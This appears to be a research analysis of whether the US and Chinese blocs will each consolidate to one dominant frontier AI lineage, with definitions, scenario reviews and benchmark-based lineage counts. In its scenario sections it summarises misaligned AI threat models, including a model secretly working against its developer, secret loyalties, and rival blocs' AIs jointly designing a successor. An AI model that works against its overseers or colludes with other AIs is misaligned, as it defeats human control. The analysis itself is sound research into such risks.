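# One dominant frontier AI lineage in each of the US-led and China-led blocs: how likely it is and what it would mean for misalignment

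## What would count as one frontier AI lineage per bloc?

Companies in the United States and China compete to build general-purpose AI models, which write, program, reason and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments could come to treat the technology as a matter of national security and reduce the number of competitors. The US-led and China-led blocs would then each have one dominant family of models by the time AI became transformative. This forecast has not come true as of the end of 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) places several organisations in each country near the frontier of AI capabilities.

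A developer makes a model in two broad stages. Pre-training fits the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then adjusts those weights so that the model follows instructions, reasons at length or refuses certain requests. A lineage is a family of models from one developer that share training methods, data and often weights, because each release reuses them from earlier ones. A flaw in one model is therefore likely to be in the others. For instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek post-trained its reasoning model R1 from an earlier model, V3. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts the two as one model for that reason.

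Some researchers define lineage by weights alone. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, call two models related only if they inherit weights from a common ancestor. This includes fine-tuned, pruned and merged copies but excludes a model trained from fresh weights to imitate another's outputs, however good the imitation. Similarly, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, treat Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated to the same company's Qwen-2.5-7B. Some evidence supports separating them. On 40 randomly chosen exam questions, a post-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B picked the same option as the original 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. Successive generations from one developer may therefore be less alike than the wider definition implies. The wider definition still seems better here because the worry is about a model's goals, which one model could inherit from another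 through shared data and methods without inheriting its weights.

The worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Every copy of a misaligned model would have the same problem, and its close relatives probably would too, so the lineage is a more natural unit to count than the company or the individual program. If, for illustration, each lineage independently has a one in five chance of being misaligned, then with eight lineages the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 83 percent, and the chance that all of them are is about three in a million. With two lineages, those chances are 36 percent and 4 percent. Having fewer lineages therefore makes it less likely that any is misaligned, but far more likely that no aligned system remains to notice the problem. This arithmetic fails if the lineages share a cause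 of misalignment, and there is evidence that some have a good deal in common. Fewer lineages also mean less outside scrutiny. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western work towards AI of general human ability, argues that a single project could probably install secret loyalties in its models more easily, because fewer independent experts could expose them.

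### Terms

Frontier means within a stated number of months of the most capable model in the world. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways to count those months, which can differ widely. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the laggard's present ability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 measured its backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. By extending Chinese trend lines, scaling01 forecast that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 only in March 2027, a forward-looking gap of 11 months.

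A bloc is a group of states whose AI development depends on one leading state's chips, capital, law or security protection. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar, with about 75 percent of global GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025, and he doubts that middle powers can escape dependence by building their own capacity. Chinese developers rely heavily on American hardware, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains, but that does not put them in the American bloc. Where the criteria conflict, it makes sense to assign a developer to the bloc of the state that could order it to stop, merge or hand over its weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led allied partnership that would gather frontier training at one cluster. Its models would count as one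 lineage even though several governments would be behind it.

A lineage is dominant if it leads its bloc by so much, or holds so much of the bloc's computing power, that no other lineage there could match it within a year. Transformative capability means AI can change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody will announce when AI reaches this point. The easiest sign to check is probably the automation of AI research, when a developer's systems produce better successors without human researchers, because it would happen inside a few identifiable organisations.

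### A rule an observer could apply

The observer picks a date and takes each bloc separately.

1. List the independent lineages in the bloc, and score the best model that each has finished, released or not, on one index named in advance.
2. Call the leading lineage dominant if every other lineage in the bloc still scores below what the leader had reached twelve months earlier.
3. Call it dominant also if no other lineage in the bloc can command a tenth of the compute behind the leader's largest training run, and the leader keeps its weights and outputs out of rivals' reach.
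4. Confirm that the same lineage passed six months earlier, because models arrive in jumps and one release can open or close a gap.
5. Confirm that the two blocs' dominant lineages are distinct, and that both are at the frontier, meaning here within eighteen months of the best model in the world.

If both blocs pass the test on the date when AI first becomes transformative, the world has one frontier lineage per bloc. The forecast is fully right only if states also caused this, meaning that in each bloc a government's order, contract, licence or allocation of chips removed at least one lineage that would otherwise have stayed within a year of the leader. If the market produced both monopolies, the forecast would be right about the structure but wrong about the cause.

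The thresholds are only partly arbitrary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling adds the same amount, a little over three months, then a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about eleven months, close to the year in the definition. IFP also estimates that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, closes about half of the lead, so the compute test applies only when rivals cannot get the leader's outputs.

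The twelve-month test will tend to detect dominance late because it relies on the backward-looking gap, and a lineage nine months ahead on that measure may already be out of its rivals' reach. The amount of progress in a month also varies. The length of software task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, on scaling01's figure, so a one-year lead corresponds to tasks eight times as long. If AI research began to automate itself and the doubling time fell to two months, a one-year lead would correspond to tasks 64 times as long. A lineage would then be dominant well before its lead reached twelve months.

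### Why the measure has to be relative to each bloc

The simplest rule would use a fixed threshold of training compute, as some laws do. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A fixed threshold is useful for deciding who must file a safety report, but not for counting lineages over time, because more models cross it as costs fall. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold also excludes almost all Chinese models for now. Epoch's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is 5.8 × 10^24, about a seventeenth of the Californian threshold.

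Defining the frontier by distance from the world's best model works better, but the number of Chinese lineages then depends on how large a gap is allowed. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, every model at the very front since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen, in data that run to December 2025. If "frontier" means within three months, China has had no frontier lineage, and one lineage per bloc would be impossible by definition even if Beijing had merged every laboratory in the country. In April 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu each released a model that Epoch scored within two points of the others, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. A nine-month window counts all three, while a three-month window counts none.

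The number of Chinese lineages at the frontier also depends on the index, and an observer who picks the index afterwards can get nearly any count. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks put it about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so its figure deserves more weight. Its method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and estimates both numbers from the pattern of successes. Epoch's index works on the same principle. The Artificial Analysis index, which uses hand-chosen weights and leans towards everyday usefulness, had Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as Business Today (2026) reported,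 declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent.

Comparing each lineage with others in its own bloc removes most of this, since an error in the distance between America and China no longer affects either count. CAISI (2025) used the same idea in its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, which described a growing number of Chinese companies at the "domestic frontier". The eighteen-month limit guards against the opposite mistake of counting a bloc leader that is too far behind to matter. It is slightly longer than the longest gap Epoch has recorded, and only four to five months longer than the 13 to 14 months by which ChinaTalk thinks China would trail if it could not follow American work.

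### Hard cases

If two American developers merge and keep both model families, the families remain two lineages for as long as each has its own pre-training runs, data and methods. The engineers will start to share all of these, and after a generation or two a flaw in one family would probably also appear in the other. The families would then count as one lineage, which may be years after the merger closes.

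*One national project with two competing teams.* Forethought notes that teams inside a single project could race each other. If each team pre-trains its own models, the project contains two lineages. If both teams post-train the same base model, it contains one lineage, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. Outsiders would struggle to tell which case applies, since a secret project has no reason to publish details of its training runs.

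*A classified government fork of a commercial model* descends from that model's weights, so it adds nothing to the count until the government pre-trains a model of its own. But it can make public measurements of the gap between lineages misleading. With enough secret data and compute, the fork might become the bloc's strongest model without appearing on any public index, and a rival three months behind the commercial version could be a year behind the classified one.

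A Chinese model distilled from an American one counts as a separate lineage because the student starts from fresh weights, its developer adds its own data and methods, and Beijing can command it while Washington cannot. But the observer should record the connection, because the one-in-five arithmetic requires a kind of independence that the two models no longer have. Distillation can happen on a large scale. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic traced 151 million exchanges with its models to a single campaign by Alibaba. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

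*Stolen weights.* If a Chinese laboratory stole an American model's weights and ran them as its best system, each bloc would appear to have its own leader, but both leaders would belong to one lineage. The laboratory would have a separate lineage only once it trained a successor from scratch. Two methods might expose the copy. Thakur and Khoury compare weights directly, and on small test models their method separated descendants from independent and distilled models without error, even after deliberate disguise. It needs both sets of weights, and the models must have compatible architectures. Zhang and colleagues need only the suspect model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 770 pairs of public models, their method detected 87.8 percent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It assumes that the suspect model's owner is not trying to evade the test, but a thief would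 be, and outsiders would not be able to question a military system.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it. If an independent developer in the leader's bloc publishes one that is nine months behind the leader, the gap is below the twelve-month threshold and the leader is not dominant, unless it holds so much of the compute that the third test applies. Open-weight models have been closer than that. Epoch AI found that they have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A Chinese open-weight model that American companies download and adapt is harder to classify. On a strict reading, it belongs to the Chinese lineage and doesn't change the American count, although a determined American company could use it as the starting point for a real competitor.

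### Outcomes that are easy to confuse with it

Four other arrangements resemble one lineage per bloc, but each would lead to a different threat configuration (how many AI systems are misaligned, whose they are, and whether they act alone, together or against each other).

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a joint AI development project, which would produce one lineage worldwide. The project would take a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination between states, and it could become powerful compared with any one signatory. A single lineage could also emerge without a treaty, through theft or through one bloc falling more than eighteen months behind. Either way, there would be no rival lineage to check it.

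Washington might also centralise frontier development in a single project while Beijing lets its laboratories compete, or the reverse. Centralising would not require nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government could monopolise the compute needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban everyone else from doing it. Forethought thinks Western centralisation might well prompt China to centralise too, so this asymmetry may not last.

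A bloc with several state-controlled lineages does not count as having one, though this is the arrangement people most often mistake for consolidation. Governments can control AI companies through contracts, equity, licences and security rules without owning them, which the literature often calls soft nationalization, and still leave four or five lineages running. Forethought states that government involvement does not equal centralisation. State control of several lineages would concentrate political power but leave the models diverse, unless common security rules pushed every developer towards the same training methods.

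Finally, each bloc may have a leading company without having a dominant one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first overall on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among Chinese models with 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two. A leader is not dominant if its nearest rival could overtake it with the next release.

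## Which published scenarios end with one lineage per bloc, and by what steps?

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is the most detailed published account of how each bloc could go from several lineages to one. It describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month and splits into two endings in October 2027. China has a single national project in both endings, but Washington merges the American companies in only one, which the writers did not consider the most plausible ending.

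Both blocs start with several lineages. The fictional company OpenBrain leads the American side, and Kokotajlo and colleagues "imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind". The others include at least five companies with serious projects, so the bloc has at least six lineages. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland list DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the strong Chinese projects and give the leader a fictional name, DeepCent.

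### China merges its companies first

In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. Hawks in the Communist Party persuade the General Secretary that China can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise AI research. The companies start by exchanging information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The state also builds a data centre with secure housing beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80 percent of new AI chips there.

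Several Chinese lineages become one when the companies start building on shared model weights. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the companies share only ideas at first, while they finish their current work, so their models stay separate. By the end of 2026 they share weights and divide the work among their data centres. One site might pre-train a new model while another produces synthetic data for it and a third runs experiments. Moving the chips and people to Tianwan matters less for the number of lineages, although it would make the merger harder to undo.

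In the main story, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute by August 2027, but the notes put its share at 75 percent, with 60 percent at Tianwan and 15 percent elsewhere on less important work. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so the remainder would be roughly 2.5 percent of the world total. Much of that is in small, scattered clusters that run things like recommendation algorithms, and it would be hard to build a rival lineage on them.

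However, the two blocs share an ancestor model for part of 2027. Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February, and by August DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and started to post-train it. Both companies then run AIs from one lineage until DeepCent trains its own successor, which it has to do once it loses its last spy inside OpenBrain. The theft does little harm to alignment in this scenario because Agent-2 is mostly aligned and the serious problems begin with the models after it. If Agent-2 had been less aligned, the theft would have given both blocs the same problem.

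### Washington merges the American companies in one ending

American officials first discuss nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, when they learn what Agent-2 can do. Advisers from the technology industry warn the President that nationalisation would ruin a successful company, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. Nationalising OpenBrain alone wouldn't have changed the number of lineages, since its competitors would have carried on.

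In August, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. For now, the plan is only a contingency in case America's lead comes under threat.

In September, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's latest model is working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo. The government responds by setting up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. This puts OpenBrain under state control but does not consolidate the American lineages, since the others are still running. The endings diverge when the committee votes on whether to keep using the suspect model.

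In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, and nobody carries out the plan to seize compute. The other American companies drop out of the story, but nobody shuts them down. Whether OpenBrain is dominant by then depends on how its lead is measured. In July 2027 its rivals release models that approach what it had in January, so its lead is about six months, which fails a twelve-month test. But on the scenario's figures, OpenBrain's overall progress runs at about twice the old pace in January and about five times the old pace in June, so those six months amount to roughly one to two and a half years of ordinary progress. Its rivals could recover some of that lead by using their new models to speed up their own work. I read this as OpenBrain becoming dominant without any government removing a competitor. The forecast would then be right about the American structure but wrong about its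 cause. That structure is also temporary, because the two blocs' AIs agree on a joint successor in 2029, which leaves the world with one lineage.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain spends October building a less capable but more transparent model, and its lead over DeepCent shrinks. The President then carries out the August plan to protect what remains of the lead. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This leaves one American lineage where there had been six or more. It descends from OpenBrain's models, since the new system reuses Agent-2's pre-training.

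The merger depends on the consent of the chief executives who lose from it. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if they resisted. In the story, the chief executives accept token payments, don't sue, and receive positions in the merged organisation. The merger also removes real competitors. If the extra 30 percent of world compute comes from those five companies, they held about 6 percent each on average, nearly a third of what OpenBrain had. None of them was close to falling below a tenth of OpenBrain's compute.

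Of the two endings, only the slowdown ending has both governments reduce their own side to one lineage. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future in which humans stay in control, and that route includes the American merger. The merger is therefore weaker evidence for one lineage per bloc than it looks, because they thought it could plausibly happen if Washington slowed down but didn't think a slowdown was the most likely choice.

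### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how quickly AI research becomes automated and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced development. A fictional company called FrontierAI leads in America, and another called UnboundAI is the main Chinese competitor in the scenarios that include one.

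| Scenario | American side | Chinese side | What changes the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Several companies throughout | No count given | Nothing; progress stalls and small models spread |
| Big AI | Three leaders and two close rivals; all five survive | Several companies, over a year behind by early 2027 | Nothing; high costs keep newcomers out |
| Diplomacy | Three leaders; a few firms hold licences in one ending | Several companies | An international licensing treaty, in one ending |
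| Arms race | Three leaders join one secret project | Companies form one consortium | Orders from both governments in 2026 |
| Take-off | Three leaders; one pulls ahead and rivals survive | Several companies; one pulls ahead | Automated research, with state support |

Arms race comes closest to the forecast. In 2026 FrontierAI shows American officials a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and the President sets up a secret partnership in government-owned data centres. FrontierAI wants to be the only partner, but the President brings in all three leading companies because he expects that to be faster. After China discovers the project, Chinese companies form a consortium with their government, pool their compute and stop publishing model weights.

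The Chinese consortium looks like one lineage, or soon would be. The American project could contain one lineage or three, depending on whether its three companies share a base model, which the scenario doesn't specify. The companies share algorithms and build the next generation of systems together, which suggests a common model, but in one ending they later try to sell models they had reserved for government contracts.

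Neither of the scenario's endings leaves a stable pair of blocs. In one, the two sides fight a war over Taiwan and attack each other's data centres. In the other, the two governments accept outside monitoring after a nuclear standoff, and the European Union, as a monitor, argues successfully for advanced AI of its own, which creates a third bloc.

In Take-off, the governments avoid state-run projects and back a "national champion" on each side. China's President arranges an alliance between UnboundAI and a large technology company that quintuples UnboundAI's compute. FrontierAI and UnboundAI then use AI agents to triple the pace of their research, and both pull away from their domestic rivals. But neither government shuts down a competitor, and EthosAI, the nearest American rival, is still operating in late 2027 and calling for a slowdown. FrontierAI also publishes an open-weight model only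 five months older than its best internal one. Any American company could download it and keep training it, so FrontierAI's lead over the rest of its bloc is less secure than its research lead suggests.

In Big AI, by contrast, power is extremely concentrated, but the lineages do not consolidate. Five American companies, each with its own separately trained family of models, dominate the market, and in one ending they are rumoured to have divided it among themselves. They can threaten to withdraw from Europe and damage its economy.

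The two publications also differ on which side centralises first. In *AI 2027*, China centralises in 2026 because it is short of compute and falling behind, and the American merger comes more than a year later, if it comes at all. In *Arms race*, Washington centralises first and Beijing reacts. Forethought expects Western centralisation to prompt Chinese centralisation, which fits *Arms race* better. But if a chip shortage is enough by itself to make China centralise, China could have a single lineage for a long time while America kept five or six.

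### How much of this is a forecast?

Each of these scenarios has one named company leading in the US, and most also have one leading in China. That alone is poor evidence that each bloc will end up with one dominant lineage. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same reason for DeepCent. Some company is always in the lead, so giving it a fictional name doesn't predict whether the others will survive.

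The device may still have influenced the plot. A story with one leading company needs only one safety team, one set of warning signs and one committee to vote on them. The American rivals in *AI 2027* mostly appear when they release a weaker model or when someone wants their compute. A version with three companies a month apart would have raised other questions, such as whether a rival's model could have exposed the misaligned one, or which company the President would have chosen to keep. The plot also depends a good deal on the assumption that rivals trail by three to nine months. Picking a winner would be a contentious political decision if the gap were three months, but a nine-month gap, with research accelerating, would nearly settle the choice.

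Other parts of the story are predictions, because using a fictional company didn't require them. AI 2027 could have included DeepCent and still left Alibaba and Tencent competing. Instead, Beijing merges the companies trailing DeepCent, and the scenario gives a cause (too little compute), a mechanism and approximate dates, so readers can check the prediction. The American merger is a weaker prediction, because it depends on a slowdown, a threatened lead and cooperative chief executives.

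Each scenario in both publications is a single path through many uncertain steps, so it is easy to read too much into them. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe theirs as something like the most likely course of events, but the most likely path can still be improbable. A story with five steps, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, has about a 17 percent chance overall. One lineage per bloc could also come about by other paths, so its probability could be higher than that of any one story. *The future of AI* provides even less basis for estimating that probability. Its scenarios were chosen partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, so the chance that both governments pool their companies isn't necessarily 20 percent just because it happens in one scenario out of five.

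The two publications are probably not independent forecasts. In both, the Chinese project moves beside a large power plant, and Chinese spies delay stealing American weights because they expect only one chance and want a better model. The later publication came out three months after the earlier one, and these details are specific enough that it probably drew on the same ideas, if not on the earlier story itself.

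Kokotajlo has a relevant track record. In 2021 he wrote a scenario that anticipated models reasoning step by step, training runs costing $100 million and broad American controls on chip exports. The export controls are the most relevant here because they are a prediction about a government. But he and his colleagues say the scenario got many things wrong, and restricting a rival's access to chips is a much smaller step for a government than closing five of its own country's companies.

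The dated notes since added to *AI 2027* about its accuracy concern timing and don't revise the mergers. According to the July 2025 note, changes to the forecasting model had pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, but 2027 remained a serious possibility. According to the November note, 2027 had been the single most likely year in the forecast, and the medians were somewhat later. In December, a graph of AI progress was replaced because of a mistake in generating the original curve.

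The timing still matters for the mergers, because the governments in the story act in response to what AI can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their account up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows, but they based it on trends in compute, algorithms and benchmarks, which don't predict a decision by the General Secretary. As of the end of 2026, the leading Chinese companies are still releasing separate models, whereas in the story they would already be sharing weights. This is evidence against the scenario's dates, but weaker evidence against its mechanism, since a slower arrival of powerful AI would also delay the moment when Beijing felt it had to act. The evidence against the mechanism would be stronger if AI automated most AI research and Chinese companies still trained their own models on their own chips.

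## How many independent lineages does each side have at the end of 2026?

Both blocs have several independent lineages at the end of 2026, and neither has a dominant one. If the frontier includes every model within twelve months of the best one, the most complete common index shows six American lineages and four Chinese ones. If it includes only models within three months, there are two or three American lineages and no Chinese ones.

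### The count on one index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing a gap in points by 14 and multiplying by 12 gives the lag in months.

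The table applies this to the best model that Epoch had scored from each developer by 1 September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led. The second column lists any newer models that appear in rankings from October and November.

| Developer | Recent model | Best model on Epoch's index | Score | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
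| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 16.6 |
| **China** | | | | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
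| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax | M3.1-Flash | M3 | 147.8 | 12.6 |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | none | | |
| ByteDance | Seed-2.1-Pro | none | | |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | none | | |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | none | | |
| StepFun | Step-5-Preview | none | | |
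| **France** | | | | |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

Three cut-offs give three different answers:

| Cut-off | Score needed | American lineages | Chinese lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 159.0 | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 0 |
| 6 months | 155.5 | 4 (adds Google, xAI) | 2 (Moonshot, Alibaba) |
| 12 months | 148.5 | 6 (adds Meta, Thinking Machines) | 4 (adds DeepSeek, Z.ai) |

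Mistral fails all three, so it makes no difference here whether a French company belongs to the American bloc.

The six-month count is the least reliable. Meta and DeepSeek each miss the cutoff by about a third of a point, while Epoch's 90 percent intervals for most of these models extend about two points either way, equivalent to nearly two months. The American count also falls to three if models must instead match the best score from six months earlier, because Grok 4.6 misses that score by less than a tenth of a point. The three-month and twelve-month counts stay the same under this test.

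In September, the leading Chinese lineages were close together. Alibaba was less than a month behind Moonshot, DeepSeek was about two months behind, and Z.ai was between four and five months behind. The American field was more spread out, with OpenAI level with Anthropic and the next three developers four to six months back. Neither bloc's leader comes close to passing the twelve-month test for dominance, which a leader fails if even one rival in its bloc has passed the score of its best model from a year earlier. Five American rivals had passed Anthropic's year-earlier score of 144, and four Chinese rivals had passed Moonshot's 141.

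A product fine-tuned from another developer's model does not count as a separate lineage. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the American company Cursor presented its coding model Composer 2 as its own, but had built it by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 therefore belongs to the Chinese lineage, even though an American company sells it.

### Chinese developers without a score

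Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and its September table has no scores for ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu or StepFun. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, covered models from most of them in November. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Chinese models with 61 points, followed by DeepSeek with 59 and Z.ai with 51. Tencent's Hy4 came next, close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Pro scored 42, level with StepFun's model and MiniMax's M3.

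MiniMax's M3 is on both lists, so it can help place the others. It was between twelve and thirteen months behind on Epoch's index, which would put ByteDance and StepFun about a year behind and Tencent somewhere between Alibaba's five months and MiniMax's thirteen. These estimates are rough because the two rankings order the Chinese developers differently. Epoch has Alibaba second, while SuperCLUE has it behind DeepSeek and Z.ai. With a twelve-month cut-off, Tencent is a likely fifth Chinese lineage, and MiniMax, ByteDance and StepFun are close to the cut-off.

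Ordinary users see much smaller differences. Arena is a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In mid-November, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported that Arena's top thirty models for building web pages included models from seven Chinese developers, among them Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi.

### What has changed since September

Nearly every leading developer has released a new model since Epoch compiled its table, and the American leaders have probably pulled further ahead of the Chinese ones. In the index Artificial Analysis (2026) updated in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. DeepSeek and Z.ai both scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker Anthropic model than Opus 5.5.

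Google's position changed within three weeks. Its Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the top of that index by mid-November, and Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Because Google led the index in November, it is within three months of the frontier by any reasonable measure, so the strictest count of American lineages rises from two to three. Muse Wonder may also have brought Meta within six months of the frontier.

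Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in October and 18 points behind by late November, based on the scores of 65 and 47 that Tom's Hardware reported. Globaia, whose timeline of AI progress uses Epoch's data, puts the best score on Epoch's index at 174. A model would then need 167 to be within six months of the leader and 160 to be within twelve, which would put Kimi K3, at 157, more than twelve months behind. The comparison is loose, since Globaia gives GPT-4's original score as 122 and Epoch's September table has 126. Still, the number of Chinese lineages within six months of the leader, which was two in September, could well be zero by the end of the year. Within China, Moonshot's lead over DeepSeek and Z.ai looks larger than it did in September, although Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max ranks above Kimi K3.1 Pro on Arena's web-building list.

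### How long a lead lasts

Frontier models usually lead only briefly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run in February 2024, and that the top place changed hands 17 times from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

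Those figures are about models, but the forecast is about lineages. Epoch's scores show that one OpenAI model replaced another in 8 of the 17 changes, so the lead passed between developers only nine times. OpenAI held the top place from September 2024 to June 2026 except for about six weeks, which were split between two Google leads. Competition at the front was therefore weaker than a median of seven weeks suggests, at least on this index. Globaia counts 12 changes between developers, which would fit with three more since the summer.

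OpenAI led for most of two years but was not dominant, because it was never a year ahead. Its largest lead over the next developer in that period was about seven and a half points, in December 2024, when o1 had just come out. At 14 points a year, that is a little over six months. DeepSeek's R1 cut the gap to three points within five weeks.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from zero to about nine months, and much of the difference comes from when the gap is measured. In late April 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the best Chinese model was 10.7 points behind on Epoch's index, or about nine months. By the middle of July, Kimi K3 had cut that to 5.2 points, or a little over four months. The gap can move this much without any fundamental change, because it shrinks whenever a strong Chinese model comes out and grows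 again with the next American one. The seven-month average that Epoch calculated for 2023 to 2025 is therefore a better summary than any single measurement.

The estimated lag also depends on how points are converted to months. The best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, lagged by an average of four months, which was a gap of eight points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. Part of the difference is that the frontier was rising faster than its average rate in early 2026, so eight points took less time to gain.

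The choice of tests matters at least as much. When Artificial Analysis replaced several benchmarks in its index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. About 60 percent of the new index relies on private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot train on. Epoch says there is some evidence that open-weight developers optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks, in which case its own index would understate the gap. Harder tasks could also explain much of the change. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent on a set of scientific research tasks where GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, but it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in the index.

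The smallest estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models come from weaker measures. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, puts the gap at two to three months. He says the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones, but Epoch's scores for the February models from Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai are nine to ten points below that month's best American model, which is a lag of about eight months. Graylin also cites the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but low prices could explain that.

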